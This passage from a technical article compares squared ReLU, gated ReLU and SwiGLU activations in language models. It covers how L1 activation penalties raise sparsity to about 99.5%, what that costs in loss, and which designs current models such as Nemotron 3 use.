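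They also conclude that the gap grows with scale, but this is less clear between the two largest sizes. The absolute difference in training loss was 0.0146 at both 14 and 30 billion parameters, so the percentage gap rose only because the loss fell. The gap in validation loss shrank. The dataset had only about 500 billion unique tokens, so the largest models saw much of it more than once, which makes their validation results harder to interpret.

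More importantly, the compared models differ in the gate as well as the cut-off. They follow the architecture of *Nemotron 3 Nano*, whose squared ReLU layers have no gate, as its size shows. Each expert layer has 130 experts with 1,856 neurons each, and the model's vectors have 2,688 entries. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) counts 23 such layers. Two matrices per expert give a total of 29.8 billion weights in these layers, which fits the model's total of 31.6 billion. Adding the third matrix that a gate needs would raise the layers' total to about 45 billion.

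We therefore can't attribute the 1% to the hard cut-off alone. A ReGLU model in the same series, with both a gate and a hard cut-off, would separate the effect of the cut-off from that of the gate.

Among ordinary ReLU models, gating made little difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter models from Sakana AI and NVIDIA scored 46.4% with a gate and 46.6% without one, at the same number of parameters. These models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the researchers warn that a difference might appear with longer training. The models in *Training nGPT* were trained on at least 33 tokens per parameter, or more than 300 if only the parameters active on a given token are counted.

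In much smaller models, squared ReLU can match SwiGLU. Ge (2026), in *ParGLU*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 75 million parameters and found a loss of 3.048 with squared ReLU and 3.064 with SwiGLU. This compares only one run of each, and the squared ReLU loss falls within the range of three SwiGLU runs with different random seeds (3.038 to 3.064), so the two are best treated as tied.

Ge's main proposal is to split each expert's weights equally between SwiGLU and squared ReLU neurons and add their outputs. This lowered the average loss over three seeds by 0.020 at 75 million parameters and 0.025 at 152 million, but didn't help at 30 million. Since squared ReLU neurons need fewer weights, they make up 60% of the neurons. A layer of this kind could have exact zeros in more than half of its neurons without losing capability, but a complete list would still have to include all the SwiGLU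 neurons.

### Pushing sparsity to 99%

Penalizing activations makes a ReLU model sparser. The Sakana AI and NVIDIA researchers added an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the average absolute activation, to the training loss. A neuron then stays active on a token only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

Without the penalty, their gated 1.5-billion-parameter model had 911 of 5,632 neurons active in an average layer. At the recommended strength of 2 × 10⁻⁵, it had 29, so 99.5% were zero. These are the average scores on seven tasks:

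| Penalty strength | Gated ReLU | Plain ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.36% | 46.57% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.20% | 46.46% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 44.83% | 44.71% |

The recommended penalty barely changed these scores or those of gated models with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters. The researchers also report essentially no drop at 3 × 10⁻⁵, but their figures show losses of 1.5 and 1.9 points. Because the drop is similar in both kinds of layer, it is unlikely to be chance.

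Even the recommended penalty raised the gated model's loss by 1.9%, from 2.255 to 2.297. That is nearly three times the increase from replacing SiLU with ReLU in the same study. On the scaling curve from *Training nGPT*, a 1.9% higher loss corresponds to roughly 30% less training compute, though this comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different models and data.

The task average may not be sensitive enough to show such a change. On CommonsenseQA, one of the seven tasks, all the models scored between 18% and 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five choices.

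The penalty makes an exact description much shorter. Each neuron has 6,144 weights, so the number of weights in active neurons falls from about 5.6 million to 178,000 per layer on an average token. The lists of active neurons are shortest for predictable text, such as parts of web addresses or "doesn" before "'t". They are longest for informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", and for the first few tokens of a text. The penalty therefore shortens descriptions least where the model probably does the most computation.

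Dead neurons don't seem to explain why this penalty makes the model worse, although more than 30% of the neurons were inactive for at least one full training step of about a million tokens. After every step, the researchers moved the gate weights of such neurons a tenth of the way towards fresh random values. This removed almost all the dead neurons and left the number of active ones at 29. The task average rose to 46.6%, but the loss stayed at 2.298. The extra loss probably comes from having so few neurons available on each token, or from the penalty pulling training away from prediction.

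Without its extra LayerNorm, SoLU made models perform like standard ones 30% to 50% smaller. These hard cut-offs all reduce capability by less, and they don't need the extra width that the Sparse Transformer needed under its limit of eight active neurons.

### Why 99% can be cheap when 70% looked harmful

Shvetsov and colleagues estimate that sparsity becomes harmful at about 70%, yet the penalty study reached 99.5% sparsity with almost no change in task scores. The 70% figure is lower partly because it pools results from one language model with those from image classifiers that tolerate less sparsity.

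Shvetsov and colleagues fixed the share of zeros in advance. With a penalty, the number of active neurons instead depends on training and can vary by layer and token. Even with the strongest penalty, which left less than one neuron active on average, a few tokens activated several hundred. A limit set in advance can't allow more active neurons for hard tokens in exchange for fewer for easy ones if it applies to each token separately.

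Model size may help, because a model with more layers can spread a computation over more steps and use fewer neurons at each one. As these models grew from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, they went from 8 to 38 layers. The average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 to 24, but the total per token rose from about 310 to 910.

The two studies also judge similar drops in performance differently. On Shvetsov and colleagues' fitted curve, performance has fallen by 1.8 percentage points at about 81% sparsity, beyond the point where they describe a sharp decline. The penalised model's 1.9% higher loss would be a similar fall on their scale, but the Sakana AI and NVIDIA researchers call it negligible. Training the same language model with fixed and with learned sparsity at the same average level would show how much each of these differences matters, but no one seems to have done this.

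### What current models use

SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted gated design, according to *Prox*, and recent changes to it mostly address numerical stability. When both of its projections are large, a SwiGLU neuron's activation grows roughly with the square of the input and can exceed the range of the 8-bit numbers that some developers now use in training. One remedy is to cap the gate and the linear projection. *PowLU* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a gate function that makes large activations grow more slowly, and tests it in models with up to 124 billion parameters. The function is identical to SiLU for negative inputs, so it produces no additional zeros.

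NVIDIA's Nemotron models are the main exception. Nemotron 3 Nano uses squared ReLU and outperforms Qwen3-30B-A3B, a SwiGLU model of similar size, on most of the academic benchmarks that NVIDIA reports for the base models. This shows that a model with squared ReLU can be competitive. It doesn't show that squared ReLU doesn't reduce capability, because the two models also differ in training data and in much of their architecture. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the family to 550 billion parameters. *Training nGPT* describes squared ReLU as part of the Nemotron 3 architecture, so the larger model probably uses it too, but *Training nGPT* recommends SwiGLU as the standard choice for its own models.

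Nemotron 3 Nano combines a hard cut-off with experts. On each token, a layer uses six of its 128 ordinary experts and both of its shared ones, which together have 14,848 of the layer's 241,280 neurons. If squared ReLU sets the outputs of 92.7% of those neurons to zero, as it does in the earlier Nemotron-H, only about 1,080 neurons are active, or 0.45% of the layer.
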